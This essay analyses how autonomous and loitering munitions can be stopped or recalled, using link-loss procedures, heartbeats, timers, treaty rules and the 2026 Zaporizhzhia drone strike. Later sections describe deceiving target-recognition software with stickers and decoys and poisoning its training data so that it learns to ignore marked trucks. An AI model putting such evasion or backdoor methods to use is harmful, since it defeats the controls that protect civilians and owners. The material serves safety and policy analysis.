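If a weapon stops whenever it loses its link, anyone with a jammer can stop it. Even perfect authentication can't prevent this, because jamming doesn't require a key. If the weapon only holds its fire, it can at least resume when the link returns.

This rule can also waste a working vehicle when nobody is attacking it. Four minutes into the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, in May 2017, ground equipment briefly lost contact, and safety officials ended the flight as their procedures required. The rocket was on course to reach orbit, according to the company's review, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). In a statement in SpaceNews, the company blamed a "data loss time out" that began with a contractor's misconfigured equipment.

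If a weapon carries on when it loses its link, a jammer can't stop the attack, but it can block the owner's order to stop. The faction that wants the ceasefire to collapse only has to jam the munition over the depot until it strikes. A designer can reduce this risk by making the response depend on how far the attack has got. A munition that loses its link before an operator has chosen a target doesn't attack, while one that loses it afterwards completes the attack, as weapons with last-mile autonomy do. The Pentagon's rule on lost communications draws a similar line. A jammer can then defeat a stop order only between the operator's choice and the explosion, but that period includes the last seconds, when civilians may run into the target area.

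Large reusable drones often fly home when they lose their link. Fern's simulation of air traffic control, which drew on a Reaper flight manual and interviews with drone pilots, reproduced three lost-link procedures then in use. In two of them, the drone flew back to base along the route it had come. A drone flying home on its own depends on its navigation, which an outsider can try to deceive. Iran claims it exploited this weakness to capture the RQ-170, though its account is disputed.

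Cameras can reduce a drone's dependence on satellites. Skydio (2024), an American drone maker, says its X10 can use its cameras to return to a known place when it has no GPS. Cameras are less useful over open water or in fog. A drone can also fail to return when no one is attacking it. *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* (Mark) describes a US Army Shadow reconnaissance drone that did not come back on its own as designed. Many loitering munitions have no landing gear, so sending one home would only bring a live warhead back to the owner's troops.

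A drone can also circle until contact returns. Under operating instructions published by the digital-rights group EFF, the Shadow does this at a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". Waiting lets the drone recover from a short interruption, but a jammer that keeps transmitting can hold it there until its fuel runs out. If the holding point is within range of enemy air defences, they can also target the drone as it circles.

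The munition over the depot would probably do better with a sequence of these responses than with any single one. When it lost the link, it could break off any attack that no operator had confirmed and climb, since gaining height often restores a radio connection. It could then circle over empty ground and, when its fuel ran low, come down at a place its crew had chosen before launch. Jamming could still stop the attack, but it could not make the munition attack a target nobody had confirmed.

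This caution prevents more attacks as jamming increases. Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of the sorties by Jajcay's team. An army losing that many attacks has a strong incentive to program its weapons to carry on when the link goes silent, even though this makes its own stop command easier to block.

### A permission signal that has to keep arriving

A heartbeat is a short signal that the owner sends at regular intervals to permit the weapon to continue. The weapon acts only while these signals keep arriving, so the owner can stop it by no longer sending them.

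Under this design, a jammer cannot block a stop, because blocking the signal stops the weapon. The faction that wants the strike to go ahead would have to forge the owner's permission instead. Each heartbeat therefore needs a tag and a number or timestamp, as a stop order does, so that nobody can keep the munition attacking by replaying old signals. The tradeoff is that any jammer can stop the weapon.

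*AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving research car about a metre long that can reach 90 km/h. A relay on board monitors the signal from a hand-held transmitter and disconnects the throttle if the signal fails. The throttle also disconnects if the car loses power, so a dead battery can't leave the motor running. A separate stop message goes out five times a second, and one button stops every car within radio range.

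The difficult choice is how many missed signals to allow. Suppose the army sends the munition one heartbeat a second, and ordinary interference destroys each with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. If the munition stops after five misses in a row, a false stop needs one signal that arrives followed by five that don't:

0.8 × 0.2^5 = 0.000256 per second

This should happen about 0.92 times in an hour (3,600 seconds), so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − e^(−0.92), or about 60 per cent. If the munition allows ten misses, the rate falls to 0.8 × 0.2^10, or about 0.00000008 per second, and the chance of a false stop in an hour falls to about 0.03 per cent.

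| Misses in a row before stopping | False stop within one hour | False stop within nine hours | Time a jammer needs if it blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | over 99.9% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 10 seconds |

Allowing five more missed signals makes an accidental stop within an hour about 2,000 times less likely, but it gives almost no protection against a jammer, which only has to keep jamming for five more seconds. The jammer doesn't have to block every signal either. If it blocks half of them at random, a munition that allows ten misses has about an 83 per cent chance of stopping within the hour.

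Real signal losses are also less evenly spread than in this example. A munition that flies behind a hill may miss 30 signals in a row, so both settings would stop it. The owner should base the allowance on the longest interruption the munition is likely to meet, not on the average loss.

Allowing more missed heartbeats also delays the stop when the owner halts the munition by no longer sending them. With ten misses allowed, the munition carries on for about ten seconds after the last heartbeat, which is too long if children are running towards the target. The owner would still want an ordinary stop order for emergencies, with the heartbeat as a backup in case a jammer blocks the order. Zittrain's coded renewals for captured tanks are a heartbeat with a very long interval, so they would be useless for calling off an attack.

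A heartbeat also requires a transmitter that is on almost constantly, which the enemy can try to locate. The munition has to stay within range of that transmitter, a relay or a satellite, so a heartbeat won't work for long-range weapons like the basic Shahed.

### Limits that need no link

An owner can also set the weapon before launch to stop on its own, so that stopping doesn't depend on an order someone could forge or block.

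A time limit ends the mission after a set period. If a ceasefire came at a random moment during the flight, a munition with a nine-hour limit would remain dangerous for another four and a half hours on average. A one-hour limit would cut that average to 30 minutes, but it would also leave the munition much less time to search for a target, which is what loitering munitions are bought to do. A time limit would also end the mission on schedule even if the target had just come into view.

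An area limit keeps the weapon inside a boundary. It can prevent a stray munition from reaching the next town or a neutral country, but it can't protect anyone inside the boundary, such as a family that drives up to the depot.

A cap on the number of attacks matters for weapons that can strike repeatedly, such as an armed drone with several missiles or an uncrewed gun. A loitering munition can attack only once anyway. If an outsider takes over the weapon or its software goes wrong, the cap limits the total damage. But every attack counts toward the cap, whether or not it hit the right target, and an enemy can use up the cap with decoys.

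Fuel and batteries limit how long a weapon can operate, even if the rest of its electronics fail. A munition can't circle without fuel, and an electric fuze can't fire on a dead battery. But the explosive remains, and someone still has to find it and make it safe.

None of these limits can change in response to news that arrives after launch, so the owner has to guess beforehand how long the war will last, how long the target will remain valid and how long civilians will stay away.

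### How well self-destructing mines worked

Landmines provide the longest record of weapons that are supposed to stop by themselves. US aircraft and artillery can scatter mines that destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to an Army manual, a mine must receive two signals at launch before it arms. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer. The mine then tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and destroys itself at once. The timers run short for safety, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the timer fails, the battery should run down within 120 days, after which the mine can no longer go off as designed.

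The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby traps, sets minimum standards for antipersonnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of the armed mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, normally a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The rule therefore allows an army that scatters 100,000 such mines to leave 10,000 active after a month and 100 after four months. For antitank mines, the treaty requires such mechanisms only where feasible and gives no figures.

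The Pentagon claims a far better rate, with 99.99 per cent of its mines destroying themselves on time. It says tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years left none active. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) compared this claim with the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had.

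The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified some of the mines. The contractor had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired antitank type, although US forces had fired only 432. The discrepancy is serious, but excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war. The Pentagon's own manager for mines visited the clearance work and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate. US forces may also have used many more mines than they recorded, which would make the failure rate lower than it looks.

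Other military evidence also suggests that 99.99 per cent was too optimistic. According to the Army manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the disputed antitank type above 7 per cent with a short timer and above 10 per cent with a long one. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. A count of failures therefore overstates the danger, because many failed mines are harmless.

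Much of the difference between tests and war probably comes from where the mines land. GAO cites field manuals that warn of lower reliability on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. A loitering munition's timer may fail less often, because it has to work for only a few hours and doesn't first have to survive being scattered on the ground. Still, its owner shouldn't assume that a time limit tested on a proving ground will work as well in combat. If the limit fails in 1 per cent of munitions, an army that launches 5,000 will have about 50 that don't stop on time.

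The Gulf War also showed the problem with deciding everything in advance. The Air Force flew more than 35 minelaying missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army report that GAO quotes. During the ground offensive, American units moved through minefields they didn't know about, where any mine whose timer had not run out could have killed them. Reports after the war recommended mines that commanders could turn on and off after laying them, to open a lane for their own troops.

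### Rockets that end their own flights

American test ranges have moved in the opposite direction, replacing the safety officer's radio command with a decision by an onboard computer. On 19 February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first launch from either of the two main US ranges to rely on an autonomous flight safety system. According to the 45th Space Wing's *45th SW supports SpaceX’s CRS-10 launch*, the computer compares the rocket's flight with rules that engineers program beforehand and ends the flight if the rocket becomes too dangerous to people or property.

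According to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, the Air Force wanted to save money and launch more often. The new system also reacts faster and works beyond the horizon, where ground stations lose sight of the rocket. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who then ran NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued that it could also be safer, because a safety officer might destroy a rocket that was approaching its boundary but already correcting its course, while a computer can check quickly enough to see the correction. Before using the system with astronauts on board, NASA still wanted assurance that it would not destroy a rocket by mistake.

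The system is now established. In January 2023 an Electron rocket flew from Virginia carrying the first unit NASA had designed for any launch company to use, and 18 companies had asked for the software. Sharing the software lets many companies benefit from careful testing, but a flaw could affect many rockets at once.

Two later flights show where such systems can fail. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path and the computer correctly ordered its destruction, but the explosive charges took far too long to break up the rocket. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), called this an "unexpected delay". It lasted nearly a minute, according to Elon Musk, cited by Fortune (2023). SpaceX has since upgraded the system.

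In March 2024, an on-board system ended the first flight of Kairos, a small Japanese rocket, five seconds after lift-off. *3rd time's the charm?* reports that the system had detected less speed and thrust than expected. Such a system depends on the limits its engineers choose, and nobody on the ground can correct a limit in the first five seconds of a flight.

Rockets are good evidence that an on-board computer can enforce limits reliably without a command link, but much weaker evidence that those limits would hold under attack. A rocket flies along a planned corridor from a guarded range, and normally no enemy is nearby trying to deceive its sensors. Destroying a rocket that breaks its limits is also usually the safe choice, because few people are beneath a corridor over the sea, whereas a munition that destroys itself over a town may kill the people its owner meant to protect.

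### Deceiving clocks and position sensors

A limit is only as reliable as the instrument that measures it. Many machines use satellite time to synchronize their parts, as the AutoRally car does with its computers, cameras and motion sensors. If a munition's time limit relied on the same source, an outsider might send false satellite signals to move its clock forward and end the mission early, or to move it back and prolong the mission.

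This is easy to avoid, because the munition only has to count the hours since launch. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses no more than a few seconds a day, and it doesn't rely on an outside signal that someone could falsify. The munition may still need a clock set by satellite to check timestamps on orders, but the time limit can run on a separate clock.

Position is harder to protect. False GPS signals could make a munition with an area limit stop well inside its boundary or let it fly past the boundary without stopping. In 2026, Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO countries. An area limit around Russia might have brought them down before they reached Estonia or Latvia. But if false signals led them astray, the same signals might also have made their navigation systems place them over Russia.

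A munition can check its GPS position against motion sensors, which estimate how far it has travelled without any outside signal, or against a camera and a stored map. The motion sensors' errors grow with distance, so they are more useful on a 50 km flight than on a 1,000 km one. If the readings conflict, or jamming removes GPS altogether, the designer must choose, as with a lost link, whether the munition stops or carries on. Stopping lets anyone who can jam GPS disable the munition, while carrying on means its area limit is no longer reliable.

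## Is a weapon without a link safer from outsiders?

The military argument for weapons without a command link predates the drones now used in Ukraine. In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012), a US Army lawyer, warned that enemies were getting better at jamming satellite communications and at cyber-attack, and that a drone tied to a human controller can't complete its mission without a constant connection. Thurnher also expected battles to become too fast for human controllers. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) repeated both points and added that remote control takes a lot of people, citing an estimate of at least 55 for a single Predator. They expected these pressures to make the United States give up its practice of keeping a person involved in decisions to kill.

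Soldiers in Ukraine have a more immediate reason to avoid a radio link. The enemy can use the signals between a radio-controlled drone and its pilot to find the pilot. Drone pilots have become prime targets, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

These are good arguments for a weapon that can finish its mission when the link fails, but weaker ones for having no link at all. Drones now in use can circle, fly home or complete an attack without a link, although Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that remotely operated aircraft cannot operate once it is cut. Such a drone could still carry a small receiver for stop orders. The receiver would give away almost nothing, because it doesn't transmit. The stream of steering commands is mainly what exposes a pilot. Removing the receiver as well brings one further security gain,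 because the weapon can then no longer accept a forged order.

One of Thurnher's own safeguards depends on a link. He suggested that a commander could set a limit on expected civilian casualties, which the weapon could exceed only with a person's approval. Without a link, the weapon couldn't receive that approval, so it would have to treat the limit as final.

### From radio control to no link

Both armies in Ukraine have moved away from ordinary radio control in steps. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. These drones unroll a thin cable that carries orders and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. The operator can still break off the attack at the last moment, and an outsider would have to reach the cable to interfere. But the drone must carry the whole cable,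 which limits its range and the weight of its warhead, and the cable can snag or snap.

In 2025, Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied on them more after SpaceX cut off Russia's Starlink terminals in February 2026. An order can reach a weapon through a mesh by several routes, so jamming one route may not block it, but an intruder also has more radios to attack.

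The next step is last-mile autonomy, in which software takes over for the final seconds after a pilot has picked the target. Russia's Lancet munition was an early example. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as tracking targets with a small computer from the American company Nvidia. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. Its account didn't include a starting number, so the scale is unclear. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

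The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds this ability to another maker's drone. It claims that the module costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone, and makes hits two to five times as frequent. A fivefold increase can't hold for every unit, because Jajcay's team already hit its target on 43 per cent of sorties.

Even a much smaller improvement would pay for the module, however. Suppose a $1,000 drone hits its target one time in five:

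- Without the module, each hit costs $1,000 ÷ 0.20 = $5,000.
- If the module doubles the hit rate, each hit costs $1,150 ÷ 0.40 = $2,875.
- The module breaks even if it raises the hit rate from 20 to 23 per cent.

An army therefore has a strong reason to buy last-mile autonomy even if the company exaggerates. But this doesn't justify removing the link, because the module works on drones that still have one.

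The last step is to let the software choose the target and do without the link altogether. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had tried letting software choose the target about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The claim comes from someone with an interest in the reputation of such drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

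### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 1 July 2026, Serhiy Beskrestnov, then advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya had attacked an important site with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. The Molniya is a cheap attack drone that carries up to 5 kg of explosive and flies 30 to 60 km. Two days later, Beskrestnov warned that Russia was using the new version on a large scale in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer protected people. Such detectors typically pick up a drone's radio signals.

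On 6 July about six drones flew into the city without transmitting. Their crews had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One failed to get round a nearby building, hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Ukrainian drone specialists, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. They found cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and the investigators say they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that listed the kinds of object it should recognise and attack, including propane tanks.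 They concluded that the crew had chosen the petrol station and that the software had chosen what to hit there, most likely the tanks.

Some of this has outside support. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The description of the code also relies on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

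The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it chose its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes. The case that it chose a target depends on the code, which shows what the software could recognise but not what it picked out on this flight. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact doesn't settle the question either. The Ukrainian conclusion is probably right, but the absence of a link is better established than the choice of target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Kramer this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

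### What a recall could have changed

A recall helps only if the owner wants to stop the attack, and there is no sign that the Russian crews wanted to. They had aimed the drones at a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say Russia was testing these drones on civilian targets such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the apartment block, but only to reach the petrol station. An abort in the final second would have come too late to keep the explosive away from the people below.

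A link could have prevented other kinds of harm. At 100 km/h, a drone takes more than eight minutes to cover 14 km. If a ceasefire had begun in that time, or the crew had realised it had loaded the wrong destination, the crew could have used the link to send the drone into open ground. Without a link, the crew could only have held back the drones it had not yet launched.

The missing link probably mattered more to the people under attack. If the drone had used a radio, a detector might have warned them, or the city's defenders might have jammed it. In this case, the outsiders who might have interfered with the weapon were trying to save lives. The defenders could still try to shoot such drones down. General Cherry, a Ukrainian company that makes interceptor drones, said the day after the strike that its products had first brought down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June. The units involved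 said this was difficult because drones that fly autonomously are hard to detect.

### Does more software mean more ways in?

The main security argument against autonomous weapons is that they need complicated software, and complicated software has more flaws. Vignard argues that autonomous weapons will inherit the vulnerabilities of existing weapons, and that the new software is harder to test. An artificial neural network, the kind of program that usually does image recognition, learns from examples and passes each image through many layers of calculation, so engineers can't find out why it gave a particular answer just by reading through it.

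The philosopher Michał Klincewicz argued in the Journal of Military Ethics in 2015 that an autonomous weapon fit to replace a soldier would be critically vulnerable to hacking because its software would have to be very complex. The weapon would need to work out which of the countless facts around it matter to its orders. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that a machine will never disobey orders out of fear or anger, but in his view the consequences of a hacked weapon would far outweigh the benefit of its obedience.

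The drones in Zaporizhzhia suggest that armies may use something much simpler than Klincewicz had in mind. A program that recognises propane tanks does not judge whether attacking them is lawful or sensible. It may contain fewer flaws than a program that does, but it is simpler because it leaves out that judgement.

Complexity depends on what the software does, not on whether the weapon has a link. The Mini Harpy can hunt radars by itself and also takes orders, so an outsider can attack either function. The same is true of a radio-controlled drone with a last-mile module. The basic Shahed has neither a link nor target recognition, so it gives an outsider fewer ways to attack it than either of those weapons. The complexity argument is therefore more an objection to autonomy than to cutting the link. It applies to both when the owner wants a weapon that can find its own targets without any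 contact.

### Deceiving a weapon that takes no orders

A weapon without a command link may still navigate by GPS, so an outsider can misdirect it with false signals, as the Texas researchers did with their helicopter drone.

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the ground. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks the aim is to rely less on GPS, which Ukraine jams effectively. An outsider would find it much harder to alter a whole landscape than to transmit a false signal. But smoke, snow or darkness can hide the landmarks, and shelling can destroy them after the photographs are taken.

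Target recognition is easier to attack, because an outsider has to change only one object. Vignard uses the example of a driverless car that reads an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Eykholt and colleagues tested this in 2018 by putting a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their image classifier misread it in about 85 per cent of the video frames they recorded from a moving car. They had designed the stickers with full knowledge of how the classifier worked, which an enemy would normally have to obtain first.

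A cruder example comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many image-recognition programs to identify a plane. Her remark suggests that fooling such software may not require any knowledge of computing, though it doesn't show that the tyres saved any aircraft.

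What the outsider gains depends on the deception:

- Disguising a real target has much the same effect as a forged stop, and it doesn't require a key.
- A decoy makes the owner waste a weapon.
- A decoy close to civilians could make the weapon attack near them. This gives the outsider a crude form of takeover, and the owner would probably get the blame.

Decoys fool people too, but an operator who notices the trick can abort and warn other crews. Software with no link will keep making the same mistake until someone updates it on the ground.

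### Tampering before launch

A crew that can't correct a weapon in flight has to settle everything beforehand, including its maps, its list of targets and the software that interprets them. Anyone who can alter these before launch can tamper with the weapon without using a radio. The owner may still be able to stop the weapon if it has a separate stop receiver that the intruder hasn't reached, but can't intervene after launch if it has no link.

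The parts come from different companies. A module like the TFL-1 adds one company's camera and software to another company's drone. Russia's supply is even harder to check, because Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson Orin there and buyers have to use resellers. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia says it can't track each device after the sale, and that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. Neither report suggests that anyone tampered with the modules, but a reseller would have had the opportunity, and an army that buys in secret can't easily ask the manufacturer to inspect them.

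An outsider might also tamper with the examples the software learns from. If a program learns to recognise military trucks from labelled photographs, someone with access to the collection could add pictures of trucks with a particular mark and label them as harmless. The program may then learn to ignore any truck with that mark. It would still recognise unmarked trucks, so a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the tampering. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. Simulated scenes are harder for an enemy to influence than photographs from the internet, but an intruder who gets into the simulator could corrupt everything the program learns there.

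Software updates can repair such faults or introduce them. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight, and this design lets the Air Force load new tactics without changing the aircraft. An update corrupted by an intruder might spread through the fleet just as easily. A weapon with no link can't receive a corrupted update or a repair while it is in the air.

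### What a captured drone gives away

The investigation in Zaporizhzhia shows what outsiders can learn from a captured weapon. Some of the Russian drones landed without exploding, and because their computers weren't encrypted, Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images and the types of target. Defenders who know that a drone looks for propane tanks can cover their tanks or put up decoys. They can also run the captured program on pictures of each disguise until they find one that works.

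Encryption would make this harder. But a munition that recognises targets by itself has to carry the whole recognition program, whereas checking signed stop orders doesn't require it to carry any secret. Even if the enemy can't read the program, they may be able to show pictures to an intact drone's camera and see how it reacts.

Outsiders also need captured weapons to find out how autonomous an enemy's drones are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about this. Even finding a computer in the wreckage doesn't prove how autonomous the drone was. UNITED24 Media describes an Nvidia module in an upgraded Shahed, but Ukrainian intelligence only believed that it gave the drone target recognition.

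### Which attacks disappear

| Attack | Weapon with a command link | Weapon without one |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the link, forging a stop, or takeover through the link | Possible | Not possible |
| Finding the operator from radio signals | Often possible | No control signal to trace, but the enemy may still spot the launch |
| False satellite-navigation signals | Possible, though an operator may notice on the video | Possible if the weapon uses satellite navigation, with nobody watching |
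| Decoys and disguised targets | An operator may see through them | The software has to cope alone |
| Tampering before launch | The owner may still be able to stop the weapon | The owner can't stop the weapon |
| Studying captured weapons | May reveal keys and software | May reveal the software and its targets |

Cutting the link greatly benefits the owner because it removes jamming, the most common attack on drones. The remaining attacks are mostly harder to carry out. An outsider usually needs knowledge of the particular weapon to fool its camera or corrupt its training data, whereas a jammer works against many kinds of drone at once.

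But the owner is less likely to notice the remaining attacks. Vignard asks how operators who are out of contact with a weapon would know that it was working properly and had not been compromised. A pilot who sees a drone turn away from its target at least knows that something has gone wrong. If a drone without a link fails to hit anything, the owner may not learn whether it met a decoy, got lost or was shot down. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies behind enemy lines without communicating, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike.

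Flaws can stay hidden for a long time even in software that experts can examine. Vignard cites Heartbleed, a flaw that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Vignard also cites a 2016 estimate that such flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. Those figures describe ordinary computers, but a weapon's software may also stay the same through thousands of flights, and the enemy can study it during that time.

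An owner could recover some of this knowledge without accepting orders by radio. A drone with a transmitter but no receiver could send back its video, and nobody could use that connection to control it. The enemy could still detect the signal, though, and perhaps watch the video, as militants in Iraq did with video from Predator drones. The owner could also see a mistake coming but be unable to stop it. A second drone could watch from a distance without giving away the first one's position, but it would need its own link.

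The largest remaining danger is that one flaw affects every weapon with the same software. Suppose an army sends ten drones at a target and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If every miss comes from one flaw in the shared software, such as a failure to recognise a vehicle under a certain kind of netting, the chance that all ten miss is 20 per cent. An enemy who discovers the flaw can put the netting on every vehicle and raise the chance to nearly 100 per cent.

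Weapons with a link can also fail together, for example if they share a key and an enemy steals it. The army can replace a stolen key more quickly than it can retrain a program, if it learns of the theft. To limit the effect of recognition flaws, it could load one program on some drones and a different program on the rest. If each program fails in 20 per cent of situations, independently of the other, all ten drones fail together in only 4 per cent of situations. Vignard notes that with such variety the army has to test more systems and make sure that they work together. The benefit also shrinks if both programs were trained on the same pictures, because they may share a flaw.

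## What do law and military policy require?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armies to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack can be expected to harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. A ceasefire alone would not trigger this duty, because the supply depot in the example is still a military target. The obligation to stop would come from the ceasefire agreement. A family driving up to the depot might trigger the duty under Article 57.

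The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a similar rule of customary law requires every party to a conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

### Does the duty require a command link?

The protocol doesn't mention command links, and no court appears to have decided whether an army must have one. Nobody can recall a shell or most missiles, and armies have fired both for decades without other states treating them as unlawful for that reason. On this view, the duty applies only while someone can still stop the attack, which for a weapon with no receiver means until launch.

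The comparison with shells is weaker for a weapon that waits. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the situation has little time to change, whereas a Harop can circle for nine hours. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may also not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Another rule in Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. If an army has two munitions that would work equally well and can recall only one of them, it would struggle to justify using the other near a busy road. It therefore seems better to read the law as requiring a link for some attacks than for every weapon or for none.

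States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. An army could therefore argue that a link is not feasible where the enemy jams every signal or might forge an order. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a link to steer the weapon, but it is less convincing against a receiver that accepts only authenticated stop orders. If the enemy jams that receiver, the army is no worse off than if the munition had none, provided the munition behaves the same way when it receives no signal as it would without a receiver.

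The legal question is harder when jamming blocks an abort command. If the operator sees the family and sends the command at once, but it never arrives, the operator has probably done everything feasible by then. But whoever programmed the munition to continue after losing its link, knowing that jamming was likely, may have failed to take a feasible precaution before launch.

Government experts argued over much the same point in Geneva in September 2026. Ireland had proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore replied that this seemed to mean constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too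 fast for a person to intervene. That is a good example for air defence, but a munition that circles for hours leaves much more time. Ireland had asked only for the capacity to intervene, which doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon constantly.

Israel objected to wording that could imply continuing control over the weapon. It argued that people can exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate the system. Turkey later recorded a similar understanding.

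The ICRC took a middle position, telling the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People can exercise some of that control before launch by limiting the area, the duration and the kinds of target. Since 2021, the ICRC has nevertheless recommended new rules to ensure human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. Its position therefore supports a link more clearly as policy than as an existing legal duty.

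### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. The principles are not binding, and "consider" is a low standard. They also don't call for a way to stop the weapon.

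The 2023 report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems recommended limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. By 18 December 2025, the draft that the group was negotiating, its *Rolling text* (2025), had added a measure for stopping the weapons. Under this measure, states should ensure that someone can deactivate them "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have built-in mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

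Because of the "and/or", three versions of the munition over the depot would all comply:

- One has a receiver and no timer. The army can call it off, but a faction that jams the order may keep it flying until it strikes or runs out of fuel.
- Another has a timer and no receiver. Nobody can forge a radio order to it, and the army can't act on news of a ceasefire or of civilians near the target.
- The last has both, so the timer still ends the mission if someone blocks the order.

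Even the Harpy, which takes no orders after launch, could meet the clause if it destroyed itself at the end of its patrol. The second half of the clause uses terms the United States has promoted since at least 2018, when it listed self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the ways autonomy could protect civilians. Such mechanisms protect people who later come across a dud, but not the family that arrives at the depot in the second hour of a nine-hour flight, when the weapon is still active.

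The draft also does not define the clause's term "timely" or set a maximum failure rate, although the same convention's protocol on mines does set one. The clause is worded with "should", and the whole draft was provisional.

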